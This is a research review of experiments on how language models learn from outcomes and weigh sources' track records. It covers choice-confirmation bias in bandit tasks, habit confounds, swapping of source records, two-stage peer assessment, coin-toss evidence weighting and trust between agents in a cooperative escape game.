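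Schubert and colleagues took the task from Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues' *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (2017). The 50 people in its main experiment had average learning rates of 0.36 after better-than-expected outcomes and 0.22 after worse-than-expected ones. Another 35 people, who could lose as well as win 50 cents, had average rates of 0.45 and 0.18.

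People were therefore much less lopsided than Claude on average, but that average combines two very different groups. A model with a single learning rate better explained the choices of half of the first 50 people. The other half had learning rates of 0.27 and 0.04, a ratio of nearly seven to one, which is close to Claude's almost nine to one. This second group stuck to one machine more than the first did when both machines were equally bad, but found the better machine about as often when there was one.

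### Good news or a vindicated choice

If players see only the result of the machine they chose, good news always confirms their choice. The rates above could therefore reflect either an outcome asymmetry or a choice asymmetry. To separate the two, Schubert and colleagues also told Claude what the other machine would have paid. A player with only an outcome asymmetry should learn more from good news than from bad news about both machines.

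Claude learned more from better-than-expected outcomes for the machine it had chosen, and more from worse-than-expected outcomes for the machine it had rejected. Both patterns favour the choice it had made. A computational model with one learning rate for confirming outcomes and another for disconfirming outcomes explained Claude's behaviour better than one with four separate rates.

In a third task, some lines of the history reported that "someone else played" a machine. Claude's learning rate for its own choices was 0.35 after better-than-expected outcomes and 0.08 after worse-than-expected ones. A single rate was enough to describe how it learned from the other player's results.

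People show a similar difference. Chambon, Palminteri and colleagues tested about a hundred people in four experiments, according to a summary by the École normale supérieure in Paris, *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020). Participants gave more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones when they chose freely, but equal weight to both when the experimenters chose for them.

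The evidence that Claude is even-handed about the other player's choices is weaker than the evidence that it is biased about its own. The single-rate explanation got an average probability of 0.77, compared with 0.92 for separate confirming and disconfirming rates in the previous task, and the method favours the explanation with fewer rates when both fit equally well. The prompt also said that the other player's winnings would not count towards Claude's total, so Claude might have treated those results differently because it had nothing at stake, not because somebody else had made the choice.

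Schubert and colleagues then trained small neural networks from scratch on similar slot-machine games, rewarding them for high winnings. The networks' weights were fixed after training, so the networks, like Claude, could learn about new machines only from the history of play. They won more than Claude or people, and their choices produced the same patterns. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may be rational, which fits the argument that asymmetric learning can sometimes earn more. However, the standard analysis may also find an asymmetry in good players that don't have one.

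### Even-handed players who look biased

In *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025), the simulated players saw the results of both machines and updated by Bayes' rule, so they gave payouts and losses equal weight. The players still appeared to have a confirmation bias when Godara analysed their choices with the usual fixed learning rates.

A Bayesian player can look biased because its learning rate shrinks, so it settles on one machine and switches less often. A model with fixed learning rates can't represent this change, so when it is fitted to the player's choices, the lack of switching shows up as too little weight on disconfirming outcomes. The networks that Schubert and colleagues trained could have looked biased for this reason, since that kind of training tends to produce nearly Bayesian players. Claude could look biased in the same way.

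Katahira also objected in 2018 that some players may simply repeat their choices. Suppose a player wins on a machine, loses on it, and then plays it again. The loss may have barely changed the machine's value, or the player may be repeating its choice out of habit. If the researcher's model doesn't include habit, it can only fit the repeated choice with a low α₋.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, added habit to the choice rule:

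log-odds of choosing A over B = β × (value of A − value of B) + φ × (habit for A − habit for B)

The habit score for a machine rises whenever the player chooses it and fades when the player chooses the other one, whatever the outcomes. The parameter φ sets how strongly habit affects choice. In simulations where players had a habit and equal learning rates, the usual analysis wrongly showed an asymmetry in learning rates, but the extended model did not. Conversely, fitting a model with habit but only one learning rate wrongly shows a habit in players who have unequal learning rates and no habit.

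Sugawara and Katahira then ran the task online, with 143 people seeing only the chosen option's result and 143 seeing both results. The usual analysis again found biased learning. The bias disappeared in both versions when the model included a habit that built up over several choices, but not when the habit depended only on the latest choice. In data from earlier research, the bias remained in only one of two datasets.

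Stefano Palminteri, who had worked on the original human studies, replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022). He reanalysed nine experiments with 363 people and more than 126,000 choices. Accounting for habit made the estimated bias significantly smaller, but the bias remained across the experiments combined and was significant in most of them.

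That reanalysis probably still overstates the bias, because habit can also look like uneven learning in the extended model. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that the false bias disappears only after about 7,000 choices, while the experiments they examined typically had 200 to 400 per person. Under their stricter test, five of ten experiments still showed a significant bias, or four if the bias is measured relative to how much people learned overall. Some of the human bias therefore seems to be real, but smaller and less consistent than the first analyses suggested.

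The objection is more serious for Claude, because none of the models that Schubert and colleagues fitted included habit, and habit could produce all of their main results. A habit of repeating its own choices would make Claude seem to ignore losses on the machine it chose. When Claude saw both machines' results, the habit would look like confirmation bias, as it did in Sugawara and Katahira's simulations. It also wouldn't cause any asymmetry when Claude learned from somebody else's choices.

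Researchers could settle the question more easily for a language model than for people. Reaching 7,000 choices would take about 73 runs of the length Schubert and colleagues used, all with the same model. Researchers could also offer the model a choice between a machine that always pays the same amount and a riskier one with the same average. In simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, a strong confirmation bias led players to prefer the risky machine, while habit led them to prefer the safe one. This test isn't very useful with people because their two learning rates differ by only about 0.1 on average. Claude's differed by 0.77 in the first task, which should be detectable, although a general preference for risk would also lead it to choose the risky machine.

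### Newer models that rarely switch

A limited search found no study that repeated the analysis with two learning rates on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is Wang, Ward and Zhang's *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (March 2026), which tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 in 200 runs of 100 choices per condition.

When both machines paid out only 25% of the time, the models seldom switched after a loss. With the least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In 90% to 97% of runs, depending on the model, it chose one machine at least 80% of the time. The models also chose the machine labelled X first in almost all runs, so a preference for a label could turn into a lasting preference for a machine. In earlier research with people, choices between two equally good machines split about evenly.

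This rigidity did little harm when one machine paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. With the same settings, the models chose the better machine 95% to 98% of the time. More random settings made them switch machines more often but also produced more invalid answers, especially from Gemini.

Wang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to slow learning and a very strong preference for whichever machine currently has the higher value. Their model has one learning rate and no habit term, so it can't show whether the language models discount losses or just repeat their earlier choices. Wang and colleagues propose adding habit in future work.

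A simple check would be to see what a model does after losing on its first choice. Suppose it expects each machine to pay out half the time. With Claude's learning rates, a loss lowers its estimate for the first machine to 0.45, so the untried machine, still at 0.5, becomes the better choice. A model that discounts losses should therefore usually switch, while one with a strong habit of repeating its choices should play the same machine again.

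### When bad news weighs more

Models don't always learn more from good news. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, learned more from bad news. They gave it the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients and had it estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The experiment measures belief in a claim, because the model made no choice that an outcome could prove right.

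Zeng and Zhang kept the model's previous estimate in the prompt and added new readings that were better or worse than the old ones. They meant the change to be the same size in both directions. A strong change altered the patient's breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points and supplementary oxygen by 4 litres a minute.

| Change in readings | Rise in estimated risk after worse readings (points) | Fall in estimated risk after better readings (points) | Asymmetry after allowing for room to move |
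|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 16.4 | 11.7 | −0.03 |
| Moderate | 30.9 | 18.7 | +0.06 |
| Strong | 45.2 | 25.6 | +0.16 |

An estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20, so Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. They then subtracted the result for better readings from the result for worse ones. By this measure, bad news had more weight than good news when the change was moderate or strong, and a little less when it was slight.

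Even with this correction, the scale is not neutral, but it doesn't explain the asymmetry. Evidence worth one unit of log-odds moves an estimate of 20% up to about 40% or down to about 8%. The rise covers 26% of the distance to 100% and the fall covers 58% of the distance to 0%, so an even-handed Bayesian would score −0.32. In the group of patients with the lowest initial estimates, Qwen scored +0.32 after strong changes.

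The readings themselves are a more likely source of error. Oxygen saturation can't exceed 100%, so a patient's reading of 97% can fall by seven points but rise by only three. Zeng and Zhang kept all readings within physiological limits, so some strong improvements were probably smaller than the matching deteriorations. That would help explain why the asymmetry was largest after strong changes and among low-risk patients, whose readings were probably already close to normal.

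Another possibility is that models raise a number more readily than they lower it. Good news raised Claude's estimate of a slot machine more than bad news lowered it, and bad news raised Qwen's estimate of a patient's risk more than good news lowered it. Researchers could test this by asking Qwen for the chance that a patient will *not* need a ventilator, because bad news should then lower the number.

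*OptimismBench* (2026) applies this kind of control to forecasts, with 60 scenarios in inverted pairs. Fourteen of the 16 models leaned towards good outcomes, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet leaned towards bad ones. The benchmark doesn't measure learning from outcomes, but such differences between developers are a reason not to assume that the results for Claude v1.3 or Qwen3-8B hold for other models.

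### Tools an agent picks and tools it is given

If Claude's asymmetry is real and carries over to tools, a failure should lower an agent's trust less in a tool it picked than in one the user assigned. Suppose the agent's trust in a search tool is 0.8. The table uses the rates from Claude's third task for a tool the agent picked (0.35 after a success and 0.08 after a failure) and assumes a rate of 0.2 after either outcome for an assigned tool.

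| Who picked the tool | Trust after a success | Trust after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| The user | 0.84 | 0.64 |

After a failure, the agent's trust in a tool falls by 6 percentage points if it chose the tool itself and by 16 if the tool was assigned. A user who wants the agent to drop a bad tool might therefore do better to assign the tool than to let the agent choose it.

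None of the slot-machine experiments tests this prediction, and the effect could be weaker with tools. An agent rarely learns what an unused tool would have returned, so it has little chance to learn selectively from the failures of tools it rejected. Wang and Koch found that newer models favour answers attributed to them less strongly than older models do, and newer models could also be less biased towards their own choices.

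The agent's own notes could also preserve its initial trust. In Zeng and Zhang's experiment, raising the previous risk estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90% raised Qwen's new estimate by 26 points, although the patient's data stayed the same and the previous estimate came with no reasons. A note that gives a tool a high score might similarly keep an agent's trust high after the evidence has changed.

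A researcher could test the prediction by writing the same successes and failures into two prompts that differ only in who picked the tool. The results should count equally towards the agent's task in both prompts, unlike in Claude's third task. The researcher would then offer the agent that tool and another one, and see which it uses next.

Habit could also make the agent return to a tool it had picked before, but it should add the same amount to the log-odds of choosing that tool after a success as after a failure. Unequal learning should have a larger effect after surprising outcomes. In the example, having picked the tool adds 0.03 to the agent's trust after a success and 0.10 after a failure. If trust starts at 0.2 instead, having picked the tool adds 0.12 after a success and 0.02 after a failure. Testing both well-trusted and distrusted tools would therefore help distinguish unequal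 learning from habit.

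## Whether models use a source's record of past answers

A model can also learn about a source by reading a record of the source's past answers. To use the record, the model has to notice which source was right more often, estimate how reliable each source is, and let those estimates affect its next decision.

Suppose two search tools disagree about a founding date. The first was right on 7 of 8 earlier dates and the second on 4 of 8. An agent can tell which did better just by comparing these records. If it started with no opinion about either tool's accuracy, it should give the first tool an 80% chance (8/10) of being right on its next date and the second a 50% chance (5/10). If one of the two dates must be right and there is no other evidence, the first tool's date is four times as likely as the second's.

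### Swapping two sources' records

Zhang and colleagues tested these steps separately in October 2026, using 13 models and 500 fictional scenarios. In one scenario, two observers disagree about which cabinet holds a binder. Trusted checks confirmed seven of one observer's eight earlier reports and four of the other's eight. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the models how many of an observer's reports were right, which observer had the better record, and which cabinet the evidence supports.

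They then swapped the two records. The swap effect is the increase in how often a model picks an answer when the source behind it goes from the worse record to the better one. It is 0 if the records make no difference and 100 points if the model always sides with the better record. These results come from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Named the better source | Gave a source's exact count | Swap effect (points) |
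|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 60.2% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 75.8% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 94.8% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 87.1% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 94.6% | 73.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0 |

All six models could nearly always name the better source, but they differed widely in how much this affected their choices. Misreading the records can't explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 gave the exact counts about equally often, yet the swap effect was more than ten times as large for Grok. GPT-5.4 did respond to other features of the evidence, and its choices shifted by 70.2 points depending on whether two reports came from separate observations or the same one.

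Naming the better source is also easier than estimating how good each one is. When both sources had been right 7 times out of 8, GPT-5.4 recognized that their records were equal 4.3% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 99.0% for GPT-6 Sol. A model that judges one source better when their records are equal could come to prefer that source without any evidence for it.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar gap between how models judge reliability and how they use it when the models rated real news sites from memory. More than half of the 299 American users they surveyed agreed that a model should change its answer more when a source is more reliable.

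Ignoring the records isn't necessarily a mistake in Zhang's scenarios, which have no correct answer until a further check settles it. Both reports identified the item only partially, and a trusted check earlier that day had given one of the two possible answers. If a model thinks there is more than an 80% chance that nothing has changed since, it should keep that answer whichever source has the better record.

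### Getting a model to act on a record

If a model had good reason to disregard the records, repeating them shouldn't change its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models by adding text just before the final question in all 500 scenarios. The table shows the swap effect in points.

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
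| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts again, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organized by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organized facts and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The weighting rule told the models to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. It didn't favour either answer. Some of the gain came from the models following an instruction, but restating the facts without the rule also made both larger models use the records more. So their original neglect of the records doesn't look like a considered judgement.

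The remedy doesn't work for every model. The 9B model still ignored the records, although the rule made it respond more to whether reports were independent. In a separate test, adding only the exact counts raised the swap effect from 0.3 to 21.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B but left it at 0.0 for the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

### Records that don't show who was right

Zhang's models knew which past reports the checks had confirmed, but an agent often has only a list of what each source answered. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave models this kind of list. In its sample prompt, four peers answer past questions, including one about the first day of spring in the United States. Jack says 1 April, Mary 21 April, Tony 21 May and George 21 March. Nothing in the prompt marks George's answer as correct, so a model has to know the answer itself to give him credit.

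An agreement asymmetry is still possible, but the experiment doesn't test for one because its reliable peers are nearly always right and the others are mostly or always wrong.

Zhou and colleagues began with two small models from 2024 (Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B) and two peers, one right in all five past rounds and the other wrong in all five. The researchers trained the models on maths and coding problems, rewarding correct final answers. They then reversed the peers' roles on the final question only, so that the reliable peer gave a wrong answer and the unreliable peer the right one. A model that always followed the peer with the better record would get almost every final question wrong.

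The trained models barely reacted to the reversal. Across eight combinations of model, subject and prompt, their accuracy changed by between −10.8 and +8.2 percentage points. The largest drop, from 73.0% to 62.2%, was for Qwen on maths when it saw the peers' answers without their reasoning. The percentages suggest there were only 37 maths problems, so this drop would amount to four problems.

The models still relied heavily on their peers. When both peers gave wrong answers on the final question, accuracy fell to between 5.4% and 13.5% for models that saw only the answers. But the models chose between peers mainly by how plausible the current answers looked.

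### Making the model judge its sources first

Zhou and colleagues' remedy was to have the model judge its peers before it saw the current question. In the first stage, the model sees only the past rounds and writes an assessment of the peers, so it can't base the assessment on their latest answers. In the second stage, it sees the new question, the peers' answers to it, and the assessment in place of the past rounds.

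They also added a reward for naming the reliable peer in the first stage. These are Qwen 2.5-3B's results when it saw only the peers' answers:

| Training method | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, reward for the final answer | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| One stage, extra reward for naming the reliable peer | 62.2% | 55.4% |
| Two stages, reward for the final answer | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Two stages, extra reward for naming the reliable peer | 81.1% | 89.2% |

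The extra reward helped only when the model had to judge the peers before seeing their new answers. In the one-stage version, it could earn the reward by guessing from the current round which peer was reliable, without learning to use the record.

The researchers then tried the two-stage method on larger 2025 models without further training. The test now had four peers, one always right and three always wrong, and 90 general-knowledge questions. The last column shows accuracy when the reliable peer turned wrong on the final question and a previously unreliable peer was right.

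| Model | Named the reliable peer | Accuracy without past rounds | Accuracy with two stages | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

The record now affected the models' answers, most of all Gemini's. When Gemini could write a free-form assessment instead of just naming the best peer, its accuracy fell more after the reversal, from 96.7% to 46.7%. GPT-5-mini named the reliable peer slightly more often than Gemini but followed it less, which fits Zhang's finding that recognizing a good record and using it are different abilities.

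A drop after the reversal is evidence that a model uses the record, but not that its judgement is poor. For a model that starts with no opinion, five correct answers out of five justify 86% trust (6/7). Gemini's own accuracy on these questions was 85.6%, so it was reasonable for it to defer to the peer when unsure. This kind of trust still lowers accuracy when every source is wrong. When all four peers were wrong on 40 graduate-level science questions, Gemini got 72.5% right without the past rounds and 35.0% with the two-stage method.

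The science questions also made it harder to tell which peer was reliable. The two smallest models tested, Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, identified the reliable peer in 40% to 53% of cases, compared with 82% to 99% on general knowledge. Guessing would give 25%. We would expect a drop like this if the models have to grade the past answers themselves. Since one peer was always right and three were always wrong, knowing the answer to a single past question would be enough to identify the reliable one. Real sources are right some of the time and wrong at others, so judging them without feedback should be even harder.

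### Whether trust carries over to other subjects

A tool with a good record on founding dates may be poor at estimating revenues. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (November 2026), Guan tested how far models extend a record beyond the subject it covers. The paper describes an invented village where two people forecast the river level each week. A log of every forecast and outcome over 20 weeks shows that one forecaster was right 18 times and the other 10 times.

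Six models then rated from 0 to 100 how likely claims were to be true. Some claims were new river forecasts. Others gave a natural or spiritual cause for a local event, such as a summer fever caused by goat pens or by spirits of the burial ground. In separate prompts, the better forecaster, the worse one or nobody endorsed the same claim. The ratings measure belief in the claim, but the difference between its ratings with each forecaster's endorsement reflects trust in the forecasters.

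The table shows how many points higher the models rated a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

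Given the river forecasters' records, a Bayesian reasoner who started with no opinion would trust one forecaster 86% (19/22) and the other 50% (11/22). If high and low water are equally likely, the ratings should differ by 36 points. Sonnet and Qwen came close to this difference, while GPT-5 and Llama gave the records only about half the weight they should have.

There is no benchmark for how much a forecaster's skill at predicting rivers should raise trust in their claims about the causes of fever. Five models carried a good deal of trust over to claims about natural causes and almost none to claims about spiritual ones. Llama limited its trust to the original task, and barely distinguished between the forecasters even on other natural claims about the same river, such as whether a ford was once deeper.

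The models may have found the spiritual claims too implausible for any endorsement to matter, but that can't be the whole explanation for Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 if they thought the source's record relevant. Without an endorsement, the models rated these claims between 0 and 7 on average, and these three rated them near 5. An endorsement from an 86% reliable source multiplies the odds that a yes-or-no claim is true by about 6.3, which would raise a rating of 5 to 25. The three models showed almost no such difference.

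Guan also told the models that they lived in a village where spirits exist, which raised the starting ratings for spiritual claims to between 26 and 63. Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek still extended more trust to natural causes. Qwen no longer did, which suggests that its low starting rating for spiritual claims had caused the difference. The new setting also gave the models a role to play, so their answers may partly reflect how a villager would answer.

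How a source explains its own success also affects how much models rely on it. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, every model relied less on that forecaster's claims about natural causes, although the log was the same. For Sonnet, the gap between the forecasters fell from 22.9 to 7.9 points. A model can therefore have evidence that a source has been right and still rely on it less on other topics because the source's method seems unsound.

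Qwen3.5-27B was tested in both Guan's and Zhang's experiments. In Guan's, it used the record more than any other model when rating river forecasts, but in Zhang's main test it had a swap effect of only 0.7 points. Guan let models reason briefly before giving a number, while Zhang and colleagues asked for only the letter of an answer. Zhang's scenarios also contained more competing evidence. Either difference could explain the gap, so one test can't establish whether a model uses records in general.

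### How much evidence a record is worth

A model may draw the right level of trust from a source's record and still change it too much or too little when new outcomes arrive. In experiments from November 2026, Li, Wu and colleagues used coin tosses to measure how firmly models hold a belief about a coin (*Same Answer, Different Future*, 2026). The same arithmetic applies to a source's successes and failures.

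They gave nine open-weight models either a full list of tosses or a summary of the same tosses, such as "48 heads and 16 tails". They then added 16 new tosses and asked for a new estimate. By varying the share of heads in the old and new tosses, they could work out how much each affected the answer:

weight of the old evidence = 16 × (effect of the old share / effect of the new share)

An agent that estimates a coin's chance of heads by counting should give old tosses the same weight as new ones. Suppose it starts with no opinion, sees 48 heads in 64 tosses, and then sees 4 heads in 16 more. Its estimate should fall from 74% to 65%. If it treats the first 64 tosses as worth only 20, the estimate falls to 53%. If it treats them as worth 151, the estimate falls only to 70%.

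The models made errors of this size. Across the nine models, 64 tosses were given the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when listed in full and of 9 to 151 when summarized. The error had no consistent direction. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Qwen3.8-27B treated the list as worth 38 tosses and the summary as worth 151, while Qwen3.5-397B treated them as worth 20 and 9. When asked instead for the probability of heads on the next toss, Qwen3.5-397B treated the summary as worth 25 tosses. Larger models did no better overall.

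Li and colleagues suggest that the models reconstruct the weight of the evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count. Reasoning before answering largely fixed the problem. Three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, so the 64 tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. When these models miscounted, their answers followed the wrong total.

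Newer commercial models did better, but not uniformly. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight of about 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as the list. GPT-6 Sol always followed the better record in Zhang's test, so a model that uses records fully to choose a source may still give them the wrong weight when new outcomes arrive.

This matters for agents that save notes between sessions. An agent may give a note such as "8 right, 2 wrong" far more or far less weight than ten outcomes unless it works through the numbers. If an agent's software summarizes the records of old tools but keeps full logs for new ones, the agent could seem stubborn about the old tools just because their records have a different form.

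### Looking for lopsided learning in a record

*Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 penalizes some forecasters more than others after mistakes. GPT-4 combined two numerical forecasts over many rounds, and before each round it saw how far each forecaster had missed in the previous one. The researchers labelled the forecasters as human, as machine-learning algorithms, or not at all, and measured GPT-4's reliance on each by how close its final forecast was to that forecaster's. For example, if the two forecasts are 100 and 200 and GPT-4 settles on 140, the first has a weight of 60% and the second 40%.

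GPT-4 gave less weight to forecasters who had just made larger errors. When both forecasters made large errors, it also gave those labelled human about 1.5 percentage points less weight than unlabelled ones with the same latest error, although its stated trust in them was not significantly lower.

Feng and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 penalised human errors more than machine errors, but their estimates don't support this. Each extra unit of error reduced the weight GPT-4 gave a forecaster by 0.063 points more when the forecaster was labelled human than when it was unlabelled, and by 0.075 points more when it was labelled a machine. GPT-4 seems to have trusted humans slightly less from the start, without learning more from their mistakes. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 learned more from failures than from successes, because the researchers measured the size of errors and assumed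 that each unit had the same effect.

A model that ignores records will look unbiased in any test that only compares its reactions to successes and failures. Qwen3.8-27B's choices never changed in Zhang's main swap test. If it also ignores individual outcomes, its reliance won't change after either a success or a failure. Researchers therefore need to check that a model responds to outcomes at all before they interpret equal reactions as a lack of bias.

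A model that always follows the better record could still update its trust in a very lopsided way. The table shows how much three imaginary agents would eventually trust sources that are right 7 times in 8 and 4 times in 8, using the formula for long-run estimates from the slot-machine experiments.

| Learning rate after a success | Learning rate after a failure | Trust in the better source | Trust in the worse source |
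|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.08 | 97% | 81% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.08 | 0.35 | 62% | 19% |

All three agents trust the better source more. If they always side with the source they trust more, each has a swap effect of 100 points, even though one learns mostly from successes and another mostly from failures. Measuring their trust in each source directly wouldn't show how they learn either, because high trust could come from learning more from successes or from starting with high trust.

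Researchers can still use written records to test for an asymmetry by adding one outcome at a time. In separate prompts, they could show a model a source's record, the same record with one more success, and the same record with one more failure. They could do this for both a trusted and a distrusted source and compare the changes in trust with those of a counting agent, which would separate an outcome asymmetry from a prior-trust asymmetry. A choice asymmetry couldn't distort the result because the model wouldn't have chosen either source. All the records would need the same form, since Li's experiments show that models can give very different weights to a list and a summary of the same outcomes.

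## How trust forms, breaks and recovers over repeated encounters

An agent at work learns a source's outcomes one at a time, rather than all at once from a written record. It may have to discover the failures for itself, and it must decide how far to rely on the source before it knows the next outcome. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, June 2026) put six models in this situation and is the closest anyone has come to a direct test of how language models update their trust. It measures trust by how often agents pay to check a teammate's work.

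### A game in which checking costs a coin

Four agents, A to D, play a series of games in which they must escape from a room. Each agent holds one simple arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers together make up the password. Agents can't see each other's answers, only which agents have endorsed an answer to each puzzle. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. An agent's score is the number of coins it has left if it escapes, and zero otherwise.

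The same model plays A, B and C, while D follows a script that sets when its answers are right. Nobody tells the other three agents when D is wrong. They can find out by checking D's puzzle and getting a different answer, or suspect it when a volunteer dies, but a death doesn't show which of the four answers was wrong.

Agents carry a running summary from one game to the next. Chen also ran a memoryless version of each model, with the same prompt but no summary. Some models check far more than others regardless of what happened in earlier games, so Chen measures trust by how much less a model checks than its memoryless version.

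In one condition, D was always right. In the other five, which lasted eleven games each, D was wrong in game 1, games 1 and 2, games 1 to 3, games 4 and 5, or games 1 and 5. Chen ran each of these five schedules ten times per model, and the first condition five times. The averages leave out the games in which D was wrong.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 | Share aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D after failure in game 1 |
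|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24.3% | 24.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 23.6% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14.4% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 25.6% | 21.7% |

### Trust in a reliable team

When D was reliable, the four larger models made 58% to 85% fewer checks than their memoryless versions. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checks by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely reduced them.

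Much of this drop reflects trust in the team rather than in D. Models usually check the first two puzzles before D's, so GPT-5.1 without memory checked D only about 0.2 times per game (7.1% of 2.80). With a reliable D, that fell to about 0.06. Most of GPT-5.1's drop therefore came from checking other copies of itself less. Opus's checks of D fell from about 1.2 per game to 0.2, which is better evidence that it came to trust D.

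The models might also have learned a routine that works, without judging whether anyone is trustworthy. One Opus agent wrote that earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern". Chen argues that a model that was only saving coins would check less regardless of D's record. Most of the models did check more when D had failed, but Sonnet made almost exactly as many checks after a failure in game 1 as when D was always right.

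### Who gets checked after a failure

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a much larger share of their checks at D after it failed in game 1. According to Chen, Opus and Sonnet responded by checking the whole team again. That description fits Opus, which made about 0.4 more checks of D per game, and about 0.4 more of its other teammates, than it did when D was always right. It doesn't fit Sonnet, which changed neither the number of its checks nor the share aimed at D. Wider caution can be reasonable in this game, since a volunteer's death casts doubt on all the answers in the password.

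The models lost trust they had already formed when D failed in games 4 and 5 after a good start. Opus made 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when D was always right, and Sonnet made 2.87, compared with 2.20.

The models checked D less again as it kept giving correct answers, but by game 11 most still checked it more than they checked a reliable D. Chen compares this slow recovery to how people give bad impressions more weight than good ones. But an agent that simply counts successes and failures also recovers slowly. If it starts with no opinion, three successes bring its trust to 80%. If D fails in the first game, it takes seven successes to reach the same level. Slow recovery is therefore evidence of an outcome asymmetry only if it is slower than a counting agent's, and Chen didn't make that comparison.

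### Whether the order of failures matters

The three schedules with two failures are more informative because they hold the number of failures constant. The table shows the share of checks that the two Claude models aimed at D over the whole run.

| Games in which D failed | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 52.7% | 57.3% |
| 1 and 5 | 36.8% | 23.7% |
| 4 and 5 | 27.4% | 38.8% |

Chen concludes that failures close together leave more suspicion than the same number spread apart. Sonnet's results fit this conclusion, but Opus's fit only when the adjacent failures come first. Failures in games 4 and 5 left Opus less focused on D than failures in games 1 and 5 did. Timing affected whom the models checked more than how much they checked. Sonnet made 2.13 checks per game after failures in games 1 and 2, and 2.11 after failures in games 1 and 5.

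A counting agent would end up with the same trust in D under all three schedules, but an agent that expects D's reliability to change would give recent outcomes more weight, so its trust would differ between schedules. To see whether this could explain the results, we can calculate how much three simple agents would trust D if they knew the result of every game and started with a trust of 0.5. The first counts outcomes. The second has a fixed learning rate of 0.2, which suits a source that can change. The third has a prior-trust asymmetry, with a learning rate of 0.3 for outcomes that fit its current view of D and 0.1 for outcomes that don't (and 0.2 in game 1, when it has no view). The table shows their average trust in D just before games 9, 10 and 11.

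| Games in which D failed | Counting | Fixed learning rate | Prior-trust asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 73% | 86% | 83% |
| 1 and 5 | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 and 5 | 73% | 78% | 91% |

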